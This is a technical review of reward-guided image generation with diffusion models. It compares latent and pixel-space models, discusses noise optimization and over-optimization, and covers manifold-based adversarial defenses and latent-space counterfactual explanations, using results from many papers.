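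Child FID can also improve while images visibly deteriorate. JiT-H had its lowest child FID, 30.6, under strong guidance, where Lee and Lee describe posterization (smooth shading breaking into flat patches) and a loss of fine detail. They count this as a graceful failure because the birds remained recognizable, with varied poses and backgrounds.

DiT failed differently under strong guidance. It reached the highest accuracy of any model, 29.6%, but many of its images shared the same pose, framing and uniform dark background. This was especially clear for the black swan and the painted bunting. The problem is obvious only across a set of images, because a single one can look fine.

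Precision measures realism as the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in the feature space of a vision network, here DINOv2. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. DiT, the latent model, had the highest precision, 0.24, but its recall never exceeded about 0.49. JiT-H's recall reached 0.59, but its precision was only 0.17 to 0.19. The latent model's images were therefore more realistic but less varied by these measures.

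Lee and Lee interpret DiT's scores as mode collapse, meaning that the model reuses a few patterns that the classifier scores highly. The scores only partly support this. Strong guidance reduced DiT's recall only slightly, to about 0.45, and JiT-B, a small version of JiT that also predicts the clean image, had a lower recall of 0.37. Recall rose steadily with the size of the JiT model, so variety depends on model size as well as on what the network predicts.

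DiT's repeated patterns resemble what we would expect if guidance exploited the classifier and the decoder made the resulting images look clean. But the second classifier also accepted more of DiT's images, so their success was not limited to the classifier used for guidance.

### Style transfer and restoration

For style transfer, Lee and Lee guided each model toward four WikiArt styles with one version of CLIP and used another version to measure each image's distance from the style. They used a separate classifier to check whether the image still showed its original ImageNet class. Each setting had 400 images. The table groups settings with similar style distances, shown in parentheses; lower distances mean a closer match.

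| Style match | SiT (latent) | DiT (latent) | JiT-H (pixel) | PixelFlow (pixel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 85.0% (5.49) | 78.5% (5.51) | 80.0% (5.48) | 77.0% (5.56) |
| Closer | 71.3% (5.32) | not tested | 63.5% (5.35) | 65.5% (5.34) |
| Closest for most models | 38.3% (5.25) | 1.5% (5.30) | 49.5% (5.26) | 37.0% (5.04) |

SiT kept more of the content than JiT-H at the first two levels and less at the third. Lee and Lee emphasize the results at a guidance strength of 10, where JiT-H preserved the content in 80% of images and SiT in only 38%. That gap mostly reflects how far guidance had moved each model, since SiT's images matched the style much more closely at that setting.

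Any protection the latent space gives was not enough to keep DiT's objects intact. At its strongest setting, almost none of its images still showed the original object, while JiT-H matched the style at least as closely with half of its objects intact.

The latent models did worse at restoring photographs. Lee and Lee blurred or shrank ImageNet photographs, used guidance to recover them, and measured LPIPS on 100 images per setting.

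| Model | Deblurring, best LPIPS | Deblurring, strongest guidance | Super-resolution, best LPIPS | Super-resolution, strongest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photograph, no model | 0.536 | – | 0.393 | – |
| DiT (latent) | 0.377 | 0.660 | 0.368 | 0.599 |
| SiT (latent) | 0.340 | 0.480 | 0.299 | 0.417 |
| PixelFlow (pixel) | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| JiT-H (pixel) | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.199 |

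Under strong guidance, DiT's restorations were further from the originals than the damaged photographs were. The autoencoder's loss of detail can explain why the latent models' best scores were worse, but not why their scores fell so much, since the same decoder had produced better images with weaker guidance. SiT, however, beat PixelFlow on PSNR, scoring 20.7 against 18.5 for deblurring when each model was at its best. Its restorations were therefore more accurate pixel by pixel, but their visual features were less similar to those of the originals.

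With velocity as the prediction target, the latent model did better on the bird and style tasks, while the pixel model restored photographs with a better LPIPS. If the latent space were a strong general regularizer, it should have helped in all three tasks.

### What the network predicts

Lee and Lee's explanation starts from the clean estimate, which guidance has to score. Write the noisy image as $x_s = s\,x_0 + (1-s)\,\epsilon$, where $s$ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The sampler recovers the clean estimate from the network's output in one of three ways:

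| Network predicts | Clean estimate | Error in the clean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| noise $\epsilon$ | $\big(x_s-(1-s)\hat\epsilon\big)/s$ | $\frac{1-s}{s}\,\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\rVert$ |
| velocity $v=x_0-\epsilon$ | $x_s+(1-s)\hat v$ | $(1-s)\,\lVert\hat v-v\rVert$ |
| clean image $x_0$ | $\hat x_0$ | $\lVert\hat x_0-x_0\rVert$ |

At $s=0.05$, the sampler multiplies an error in the predicted noise by 19, an error in the velocity by 0.95, and an error in the clean image by 1. A poor clean estimate gives a poor reward gradient, and the diffusion model's pull toward realistic images is weakest this early in sampling. Lee and Lee also bound the total error over a sampling run. If all three networks made equally large errors and sampling began at $s=0.01$, the bound for noise prediction would be 3.6 times the bound for clean-image prediction, and the bound for velocity prediction would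 be half the clean-image bound.

On these formulas alone, predicting the velocity would be best. Predicting the clean image is better only if the network's errors are less than about half as large as when it predicts the velocity. Lee and Lee argue that they are much smaller, because noise varies in every dimension of pixel space while clean images vary in few. If errors grow with the square root of the number of dimensions in which the target varies, predicting the noise of an ImageNet picture should give an error 68 to 87 times as large as predicting the picture.

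They support this with an experiment by Li and He, who trained the same pixel transformer on each target. Its FID was 8.6 when it predicted the clean image, 96.5 for the velocity and 372.4 for the noise. Li and He note that clean-image prediction goes back at least to DDPM, an early diffusion model. Its developers found that predicting the noise worked substantially better, and later models also predicted the noise.

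DiT's latent codes contain 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels, so by the square-root rule its errors in predicting noise should be about seven times smaller. Compression would therefore make the clean estimate more accurate even if the decoder filtered nothing from the reward gradient.

The division by $s$ is not necessarily a problem, because near pure noise the input is almost entirely noise, which makes the noise easy to predict. A network that returned its input unchanged would have an error of $s\,\lVert x_0-\epsilon\rVert$, and the factor $s$ would cancel the division. Lee and Lee acknowledge that the total error grows without limit only if the network's error does not vanish at high noise, and they cite evidence that it does not vanish in practice.

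### How well the comparison isolates the cause

Lee and Lee admit that the four models differ in more than their prediction target, and they rely on several comparisons that each remove some of the other differences.

DiT and SiT are the best-matched pair. They share an architecture, size, training data and autoencoder, but use different samplers. SiT had the better Child FID at equal accuracy. Model size doesn't explain the JiT family's advantage. JiT-B has 131 million parameters, about a fifth as many as DiT or SiT, yet its best Child FID of 31.3 was better than either of theirs. JiT-H also had the lowest Child FID when Lee and Lee replaced DPS with LGD or FreeDoM, and when they repeated the test on 34 butterfly species.

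Their toy experiments with small networks don't have these confounds. On the crossed lines in 512 dimensions, velocity prediction placed 21.5% of samples near the data, between clean-image prediction and noise prediction. On two half-circles, clean-image prediction placed 85.8% near the data, velocity prediction 11.2% and noise prediction 0%. But clean-image prediction scored only 72.4% on the lines in 128 dimensions, compared with 93.3% in 512, which suggests that results could vary a lot between training runs. Lee and Lee also evaluated each image setting with a single random seed.

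They have good evidence that the prediction target matters, but weaker evidence that the target, rather than the space, is the main cause. They base that second claim on PixelFlow and JiT-H, which performed very differently even though both work in pixel space. But the two also differ in design, since PixelFlow generates an image in four stages. SiT and PixelFlow also performed differently despite sharing a prediction target, which suggests that the space can matter too.

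The bird test included no latent model that predicts the clean code. Such a model would show whether JiT-H succeeds because of its prediction target or because it needs no decoder. The test also lacked a pixel model that predicts noise. Lee and Lee considered retraining JiT to predict noise, but judged from Li and He's results that its images would be too poor to evaluate. They also note that the autoencoder's eightfold reduction in height and width may make fine-grained guidance harder, but they did not test this.

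### Optimizing the noise of a latent model

Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) tests whether a latent model's images stay realistic under much stronger optimization for a reward. Like D-Flow, it optimizes the starting noise by backpropagating the reward from the finished image, but it also optimizes the noise that the sampler adds at each step. The main experiments in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, so the optimizer could adjust about 836,000 numbers, 51 times as many as the latent code holds.

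The decoder did not prevent reward exploitation. When the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was the image's average brightness, 50 rounds of optimization produced a white duck. The DNO paper attributes such failures to noise that would almost never be drawn from a Gaussian, where the network's predictions are unreliable. It distinguishes them from cases in which the reward itself can be raised through a shortcut and the images still look like the model's ordinary output.

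The proposed remedy is a penalty on improbable noise. The program cuts the noise into $m$ short vectors $w_i$ of two numbers each and computes

$$M_1=\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_i w_i\Big\rVert,\qquad M_2=\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}-I\Big\rVert.$$

For Gaussian noise, the average is close to zero and the covariance is close to the identity matrix $I$, so both values are small. Standard inequalities give an upper bound on the probability that each value would be as large as the one observed, and the penalty grows as that bound shrinks. The program repeats the check on random rearrangements of the numbers, because optimization could otherwise produce a pattern in their order that the check misses. Like D-Flow's penalty on length, this penalty would miss a single extreme number.

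With the brightness reward, the penalty slowed optimization slightly but kept the images much closer to their prompts. The test with learned rewards is more relevant to exploitation. The DNO paper optimized one of three scores trained on human ratings or choices (Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore) and used the other two as checks. When DNO optimized the Aesthetic Score without the penalty, both other scores fell. The penalty prevented this without noticeably slowing the rise in the Aesthetic Score.

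This shows that a latent model's reward can rise while its images get worse by other measures. The paper did not run a pixel model, so it does not show whether one would have done better or worse.

### Did later studies find the same failure?

Later studies reran DNO on the same model and found that the outcome depends heavily on the reward. In November 2025, *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* used DNO to maximize PickScore, which rose from 0.218 to 0.289. HPSv2 and ImageReward also rose, and only the Aesthetic Score fell, from 5.23 to 5.08. When the target was a small JPEG file, the average size dropped from 81 to 30 kilobytes and all four preference scores fell sharply, with the Aesthetic Score going from 5.24 to 3.99. File size has little to do with image quality, so minimizing it rewards blank pictures.

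*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reran DNO in 2026 with HPSv2 as the target, and every other score rose. It also included a control that generates ten ordinary images and keeps the one with the highest HPSv2 score. This control can select an image with a flaw that raises its score, but it can't push the model to create one.

| Model and method | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
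|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unguided | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 |
| Best of ten | 27.48 | 21.35 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.565 |
| DNO | 33.70 | 22.29 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.591 |
| SDXL, unguided | 28.19 | 22.58 | 30.78 | 82.60 | 0.874 |
| Best of ten | 30.90 | 23.10 | 31.06 | 84.33 | 1.155 |
| DNO | 38.23 | 24.02 | 31.09 | 83.77 | 1.145 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO raised the target score by 10.2 points, while best-of-ten raised it by 4.0. The two methods did about equally well on ImageReward and on CLIPScore and VQAScore, which measure how well an image matches its prompt. The pattern was the same on SDXL, a larger latent model. Only PickScore rose more with DNO than with best-of-ten. Like HPSv2, PickScore is a version of CLIP trained on human choices, so the two may share blind spots. Much of DNO's extra reward therefore seems specific to the kind of network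 it was optimizing, though no score fell below its starting value.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) found clearer damage. Given a prompt for a fly and guided by the Aesthetic Score, DNO produced an attractive image with no fly. A reward for darkness led to nearly black images that left out the white cat in the prompt. Zhai and colleagues argue that penalties on the noise can't prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. That argument applies to penalties on how far the noise moves, whereas DNO penalizes noise that no longer looks Gaussian, but their images show that DNO can still fail.

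Their own method penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved from the unguided model's. People preferred its images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the Aesthetic Score as the reward, but in only 55.8% on SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward and different prompts. The model, the reward or the prompts could explain the smaller margin.

### A different space for guidance

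The null-text study attributes these failures to the space being optimized. It describes pixel space and latent space as "almost equivalently" prone to exploitation, because both have many dimensions and little structure. Its method instead optimizes the null-text embedding, the array of numbers that stands for an empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. This embedding lies in the space where the text encoder represents meaning, so changing it should change what the image shows rather than add meaningless patterns.

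With PickScore as the target, the method reached 0.315, compared with 0.289 for DNO, and also did better on the other three scores. In a study, 16 participants ranked its images first 42% of the time, DNO's 31%, and those from a third method, which selects among many candidate samples, 27%.

The improvement comes only partly from the choice of space. The method also penalizes changes to the embedding and to the model's predictions, and it picks the best of three candidates at each denoising step. When the study used HPSv2 as the target and weakened the embedding penalty fivefold, ImageReward fell from 0.741 to 0.303, slightly below the 0.332 of unguided images. The JPEG reward still did damage when the method worked in the text space, lowering the Aesthetic Score from 5.24 to 4.65, about half the drop with DNO.

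## Can a reward be fooled by images inside the decoder's range?

Researchers faced this question several years before MPGD, in work on adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that still cause a classifier to mislabel them. Around 2018, several groups tried to protect classifiers by projecting every input onto the range of a generative model.

Reward guidance closely resembles an adversarial attack, except that the guided image doesn't have to stay near a given photograph. Guidance can therefore use any exploit that lies near a photograph, but failing to find one there doesn't rule out exploits farther away.

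### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa built their 2018 defense, Defense-GAN, on a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator $G$ turns a random code into an image, so it plays the decoder's part, but there is no encoder. To classify an image $x$, the program has to search for the code whose image comes closest,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|,$$

and it gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. Unlike the steps in MPGD-AE, this is a projection in the ordinary sense. If the generator can't produce the adversarial pattern, the nearest image in its range lacks the pattern, and the classifier receives a clean picture.

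Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested Defense-GAN on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. They looked for misclassified images within the generator's range and succeeded every time. A perfect projection would not change such an image, because it is already in the range. On average, fooling the classifier from inside the range took a change 1.46 times as large as fooling it without the restriction.

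The real Defense-GAN resisted attack better than a perfect projection would have, because its search rarely finds the exact nearest image, and the slightly different one it returns often no longer fools the classifier. Athalye and colleagues therefore needed a second method, which reduced accuracy from the claimed 96% to 55%. They also broke PixelDefend, which used a different generative model for the same purpose, reducing its accuracy on small color photographs from a claimed 46% to 9%.

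Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, completed the attack on Defense-GAN by searching over codes while allowing for the projection's errors. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with its designers' settings. They also cite the designers' warning that a longer search for the nearest image can lower accuracy because the projection starts to reproduce the adversarial pattern, a weakness that MPGD-AE shares.

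In another experiment, Jalal and colleagues looked for pairs of codes that produce nearly identical faces but different outputs from a gender classifier. Of the pairs they generated, 93% stayed within their limit on how much the two faces could differ, and in 57% of those, the classifier labeled the two faces differently. The faces often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes. Some may have been borderline cases, where a small visible change could justify a different label.

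Guiding a latent diffusion model through its decoder resembles the search that succeeded every time on MNIST. Both adjust a code directly and score the decoded image, without an inexact projection that could disrupt an exploit. The diffusion model's denoising can still disrupt one, but that protection doesn't come from the decoder's range.

### Gaps between classes

The images that Athalye and colleagues found still looked like ordinary digits, but a generator's range can also contain images that look like nothing in the data. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, proved a version of the earlier point that a continuous decoder has to produce images that lie between goldfinches and trucks.

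Suppose the real images form $n_X$ separate pieces, too far apart for noise in the data to connect, and the generator draws its codes from a mixture of $n_Z$ Gaussians. If $n_Z < n_X$ and the generator is continuous, the region where the generator's probability density is at least a certain threshold can't have the same number of pieces as the corresponding region for real images. So however well the generator is trained, some image has a density at or above the threshold under the generator but below it among real images.

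Jang and colleagues illustrated the theorem with points in a plane arranged as two half-moons, three spirals or two circles. Models that drew codes from too few Gaussians also generated points in the gaps, connecting the shapes. They then moved points off the shapes by 0.2 and used each model to project them back. On the half-moons, the average error was 0.65, more than three times the displacement, because some searches ended on the wrong half-moon or in the gap. A model with one Gaussian per shape, trained with class labels, reduced the error to 0.15. The reductions on the other two datasets were similar.

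A deterministic diffusion sampler maps a single Gaussian to images continuously, as a GAN does, so the theorem applies to the whole sampler too. A class label or prompt should help, because the model then has to cover only one class at a time. The argument shows that unrealistic images exist in the range, but not how often guidance reaches them. It also assumes that the classes don't touch. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that classes often do touch, even among handwritten digits, where a 7 and a 1 can be indistinguishable. An image between two such classes is ambiguous but still realistic.

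### Misclassified images on a known manifold

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether a misclassified image lies on the data manifold or only in the range of an imperfect generator. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by making artificial images from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they knew the exact process that produced every image, they knew the manifold.

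They first made ordinary adversarial examples by changing pixels, then found the point on the manifold nearest to each one. This was almost always the original image, so the changes had left the manifold almost at right angles, as the geometric account of reward guidance predicts. Projecting the examples onto the true manifold would have undone the changes.

Stutz and colleagues then searched only along the manifold. They still found misclassified images, but these were "significantly harder to obtain" and showed clear transformations of the original letter. On handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where they had to train generative models to approximate the manifold, the changes were still meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On celebrity faces, which their models reproduced poorly, most of the misclassified images were not very realistic.

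Kindermans and Staats trained a classifier to decide whether a drawn curve crossed itself. A program could compute the correct answer for any curve, which let them train on 66 million images and check whether a change to the latent code had altered the true label.

| Test | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.75% |
| Small changes to the pixels | 12.86% |
| Changes to the code, most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
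| Small changes to the pixels, classifier trained on noisy images | 92.84% |

Changing the pixels lowered the classifier's accuracy by 86 percentage points, while changing the latent code lowered it by 4. Larger changes to the code did not lower accuracy further. They changed the true label more often, but they could also make the curve easier to classify. This is encouraging for guidance, which isn't limited to small changes.

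The errors that remained after changes to the code tended to lie near the true boundary between the two classes, where people also find the curves ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats conclude that the idea behind defenses such as Defense-GAN is sound, but that they failed in practice because learning an accurate manifold is very difficult.

The experiment differs from real image generation in two ways that limit what it implies about rewards. Its range contained only valid curves, while a real decoder's range is much larger than the data manifold. Its classifier also had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet contains, all with exact labels. Comparable data doesn't exist for aesthetic ratings or human preferences, so those rewards probably make more errors on realistic images.

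Judging exploits by eye can be misleading, because a change that looks meaningful may affect the score mostly through something else. The pixel changes that fooled the classifier trained on noisy images were concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve, such as a crossing. But when Kindermans and Staats split these changes into parts along and off the manifold, most of the effect came from the part off the manifold.

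### Explaining classifiers with latent changes

Researchers who use latent changes to explain classifiers need those changes to be meaningful. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an image that answers a question such as "What would have to change for the classifier to detect a smile?" The alteration is useful only if people can see and understand it, since an adversarial example would also change the classifier's answer but wouldn't explain it.

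Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, produced counterfactual explanations by following a classifier's gradient in latent space, with no penalty for unrealistic changes. On MNIST, the method turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. On celebrity faces, using StyleGAN3, a GAN, it added or removed smiles and changed features such as makeup. They note that the method works only when the latent space represents the image well. For some photographs, the closest face StyleGAN3 could produce already differed in profile, eyes or hair. They also aimed for a probability of only 0.75 for the target answer, so their results provide little evidence about strong guidance.

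Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, using the same type of autoencoder as He and colleagues. Following the gradient in its latent space produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Adding a diffusion model that worked on the latent codes made the changes more meaningful.

The choice of generator may explain the difference. StyleGAN3 was trained only on faces and represented each one with a few hundred numbers, which leaves little room for a hidden pattern. A general-purpose autoencoder has to reconstruct almost any picture, including its fine texture, so its decoder can produce many faint patterns that affect a classifier. Stable Diffusion uses this kind of decoder, and the result suggests that such a decoder needs the diffusion model to keep changes meaningful.

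Farid and colleagues found it useful to filter the classifier's gradient even with the diffusion model. Their filter divides the latent code into small patches and compares the gradient in each patch with the direction in which the class label shifts the diffusion model's prediction. It sets the gradient to zero in patches where the two directions are very different.

| Method on ImageNet | FID (lower is better) | Images that changed to the target class |
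|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion, no filter | 21.70 | 98.4% |
| Latent diffusion with filter | 14.03 | 83.1% |

The program rescales the gradient to a fixed length after filtering, so the filter doesn't automatically weaken guidance. Images made with and without the filter also differed from the originals by almost the same amount. So some of the class changes that the filter prevented were probably adversarial, even though the decoder produced every image made without the filter.

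*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* criticizes the whole approach on the grounds that ordinary decoders can't guarantee meaningful or smooth changes. More recently, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) dispenses with gradients. It approximates the classifier by a linear score $w^\top z$ and moves the code along one chosen component $v_k$:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k.$$

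Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that the score changes from $w^\top z$ to $-w^\top z$, which reverses the decision. The method still edits a latent code, but it can move the code along only one direction at a time, rather than anywhere in the decoder's range.

### Over-optimization without a flawed reward

The problems described so far arise because the reward scores some images wrongly. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that guidance can over-optimize even a reward with no flaws, because of how samplers estimate the guidance term.

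The correct guidance term described earlier is the gradient of $\log\,\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda R(x_0))\,|\,x_t]$, where $\lambda$ sets the guidance strength. Samplers can't compute this average over all possible clean images, so they estimate it from a few guesses, often only one. With a single guess, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the gradient of $\lambda R$ at that guess.

Dandapanthula and Boffi solved a simple case exactly, in which the data follow a Gaussian with variance $v$ and the reward $-(x-a)^2$ is highest at a target $a$. The table uses their formulas to show, at several strengths, how far the average sample moves from the data's mean toward the target and how much of the original variance remains.

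| $\lambda v$ | Movement toward target, correct | Movement, one guess | Variance left, correct | Variance left, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 91% | 116% | 9% | 0.005% |

Weak guidance is nearly correct, but at higher strengths the average sample overshoots the target and the samples become almost identical, because a single guess ignores uncertainty about the clean image. In this example, the correct term equals the one-guess term divided by $1 + 2\lambda\sigma_t^2$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the clean images that could still result from the current noisy sample. At the start of sampling, the noisy sample does not yet narrow down the clean image, so $\sigma_t^2 = v$, and at $\lambda v = 1$ the one-guess term is three times too strong. Scoring the clean estimate, as DPS does,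 gives the same gradient as the one-guess term here because the data are Gaussian and the reward is quadratic.

Using more guesses helps very little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using $k$ guesses moves the samples away from the one-guess result by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log k}$. They propose doing the missing division directly, which weakens guidance early in sampling and restores its full strength by the end. For real images the variance is unknown, so users have to tune it.

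A projection would not correct this error. Suppose real images lie on the line $n = 0$, their content $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is $-(u-3)^2$ with $\lambda = 1$. Correct guidance would produce images whose $u$ has mean 2 and variance 0.33, but one-guess guidance gives a mean of 3.23 and a variance of 0.14. A perfect projection only changes $n$, setting it to 0, so it has no effect on these images, which are already on the manifold. Each image could occur in the real data, but the sampler produces them with the wrong frequencies, which no test of a single image can detect.

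The formulas also give no movement in directions where the data have zero variance. For Gaussian data, the whole error therefore lies along the manifold, in the directions a projection is designed to preserve. The loss of variance resembles the repeated poses and backgrounds in DiT's bird images, but Lee and Lee did not test whether it explains them.

Dandapanthula and Boffi tried their correction on FLUX.1, a large latent text-to-image model. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance produced flat blue images that lost the artist or the candles in the prompt. With a reward for brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene. The corrected version kept the artist, the candlelight and the welder while reaching high rewards. With ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, ordinary guidance brightened the lamps in a market scene but left the rest washed out,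 while the correction improved the whole scene more evenly. Both methods used the same decoder, so keeping images within its range did not prevent the failures. The evidence is mostly example images, and the proofs cover only Gaussian data or mixtures of Gaussians with simple rewards.

Guidance from a few guesses can also fail to favor the better of two distant groups of images. If the groups are equally common and the reward is constant within each but higher in one, the reward's gradient is zero and guidance leaves the split at 50–50. Projection can't help either, because both groups are realistic. Generating $n$ images and keeping the one with the highest reward gives an image from the better group with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, or 94% for four images.

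### What a range constraint can prevent

Restricting images to the decoder's range removes exploits that depend on pixel patterns the decoder can't produce. The experiment with letters suggests that these include most of the easiest ways to fool a classifier. The protection is complete only if the finished image comes straight from the decoder, as in MPGD-LDM. It also depends on the range being narrow, and the imperceptible changes that Farid and colleagues found show that a general-purpose autoencoder can still produce many of the patterns that exploits use.

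Exploits inside the range become harder to find, but this may not matter much for guidance. Needing a change 1.46 times as large constrains someone who has to keep an image looking the same, but an optimizer with no such limit can take more or larger steps. Retraining the reward addresses these exploits more directly. Jalal and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on the misleading pairs they had found and raised its accuracy on adversarial examples to 96.3%, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method. Retraining the gender classifier in a similar way reduced the share of pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%. But training on too many generated images could make the MNIST classifier learn the generator's artifacts and do no better than guessing on real digits.

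The constraint doesn't correct a reward that misjudges realistic images, such as the classifier that treats grass as evidence of a dog. It also doesn't exclude unrealistic images in the gaps between classes, which are within the range, or prevent the over-optimization that comes from the guidance estimate. More training data can reduce errors on realistic images. When Stutz and colleagues gave their classifiers more images, misclassifications along the manifold became rarer, but ordinary adversarial examples remained about as effective. A range constraint helps against ordinary adversarial examples but not against errors on realistic images, so it can complement a better reward but can't replace one.

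## What does a decoder do with codes it was not trained on?

A decoder turns any array of numbers of the right size into an image, but it is trained only on the codes that the encoder produces from real images, which are a tiny fraction of the possible arrays. Reward guidance doesn't keep a code within that fraction, because each update moves the code in whatever direction raises the score of the decoded image. When the code becomes unlike the ones it was trained on, the decoder may produce a visibly damaged image, or a normal-looking one that doesn't reveal how far the code has moved.

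A small example shows how a decoder can hide a code's move away from those of real images. Suppose a code has two numbers, and $z_2 = 0$ for every real image. The decoder turns $z_1$ into visible content $u = z_1$ and $z_2$ into a faint pattern $n = 0.05\,z_2$. The reward is $u + 100n$. At $(0,0)$ its gradient with respect to the code is $(1,5)$, so a step of size 1 moves the code to $(1,5)$. The reward rises by 26, and 25 of that comes from the pattern. The code has moved five times as far along $z_2$ as along $z_1$, yet the pattern is only a quarter as large as the change in content. If the decoder multiplied $z_2$ by a larger factor, the same displacement would be easy to see.

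If the gain were zero, guidance would not move $z_2$ at all, because moving it would change neither the image nor its score. A reward that scores images can push a code only in directions that change the image at least slightly. The displacement can stay hidden only if the reward network responds to a change that people overlook or mistake for ordinary content.

### Molecules that score well and fail inspection

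Some of the clearest evidence of damage comes from drug design, where a program can check whether the decoder's output is valid. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021) searched the latent spaces of variational autoencoders (VAEs) in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*. Training a VAE keeps its codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. One of the VAEs represented molecules as strings of characters, and a string that breaks the rules of the notation doesn't describe a molecule. The search's score measured how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, with penalties for large rings and for being hard to synthesize.

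When the search stayed fairly close to the center of the latent space, 22% of the decoded strings were valid. Doubling the bounds of the search reduced this to 1%.

A second VAE assembled molecules from known fragments, so all of its molecules were valid and its failures were harder to notice. Notin and colleagues used gradient ascent to raise the score, then applied filters that reject molecules likely to be unstable, reactive or impractical to make.

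| Limit on the search | Average score of the top ten | Share passing the filters | Average score of the top ten that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Stay near typical codes | 2.5 | 82% | 2.0 |
| Avoid high decoder uncertainty | 6.0 | 89% | 5.3 |

The unlimited search scored by far the highest, but almost none of its molecules were usable. An image decoder that gives every code a photographic texture could fail in the same way.

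The most successful limit relies on decoder uncertainty. The program runs many versions of the decoder, each with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and compares their outputs. If $y$ is the output and $\theta$ stands for the weights of one version, the uncertainty at a code $z$ is

$$H\big[p(y\,|\,z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\big[p(y\,|\,z,\theta)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The first term is the entropy of the average of all the versions, and the second is the entropy of a typical single version. The difference is large when each version is confident but the versions disagree, which usually means that the training data provided little information about codes like $z$. During gradient ascent, the program rejects any step to a code whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile for the training examples.

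Uncertainty is a better guide than distance from the center to whether a code will decode to a valid molecule. Even among codes far outside the usual range, those below the uncertainty threshold decoded to valid molecules much more often than those above it. This explains why limiting uncertainty allowed higher scores than staying near typical codes.

Notin and colleagues also maximized the thickness of a handwritten 3. Limiting the decoder's uncertainty kept the digit recognizable as it thickened, whereas maximizing thickness without a limit eventually produces a white blob. But they designed their uncertainty estimate for discrete outputs, such as characters, atoms or black-and-white pixels, for which a decoder gives probabilities. A decoder for color photographs usually returns a single value for each pixel, so it would need a different measure of disagreement.

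### Brain scans and census records

Latent optimization can also damage images directly. In *ACAT*, Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) altered brain scans until a classifier no longer detected a stroke lesion. They first tried latent shift, an existing method that takes one step along the classifier's gradient in an autoencoder's latent space. They tested many step lengths on two scans with a predicted lesion probability close to 1, and the lowest probabilities they reached were 0.51 and 0.46.

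On the first scan they also took many steps, recalculating the gradient each time. With large steps the probability became low but then rose again, and with small steps it never became low. The best image from every run differed greatly from the original scan and no longer showed anything meaningful, so none was useful as an explanation, even where the classifier's score had improved.

Their remedy is to penalize the distance between the new code and the code of the original scan $x$, by minimizing

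$$L\big(D(z)\big) + \alpha\,\lVert z - E(x)\rVert_1,$$

with $\alpha = 100$. The lesion probability then fell below 0.2 within 20 steps on both scans. In the example that Fontanella and colleagues show, most of the change was in the area of the lesion.

One or two scans are not much evidence, and the autoencoder had no bottleneck, so its decoder could probably produce a wider range of images than the decoder of an autoencoder that compresses. The penalty also requires an original image, which guidance that starts from noise doesn't have, although a program could use the clean estimate from an unguided run instead.

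*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* used a larger sample of census records. A VAE compressed 13 features of each person into a code of 5 numbers, and gradient descent changed the code until a classifier predicted a high income. The paper used 7,859 records to compare ordinary gradient descent with a method that takes the decoder into account.

| Steps | Distance to nearest real record, ordinary | Distance, decoder-based | Classifier's confidence, ordinary | Confidence, decoder-based |
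|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
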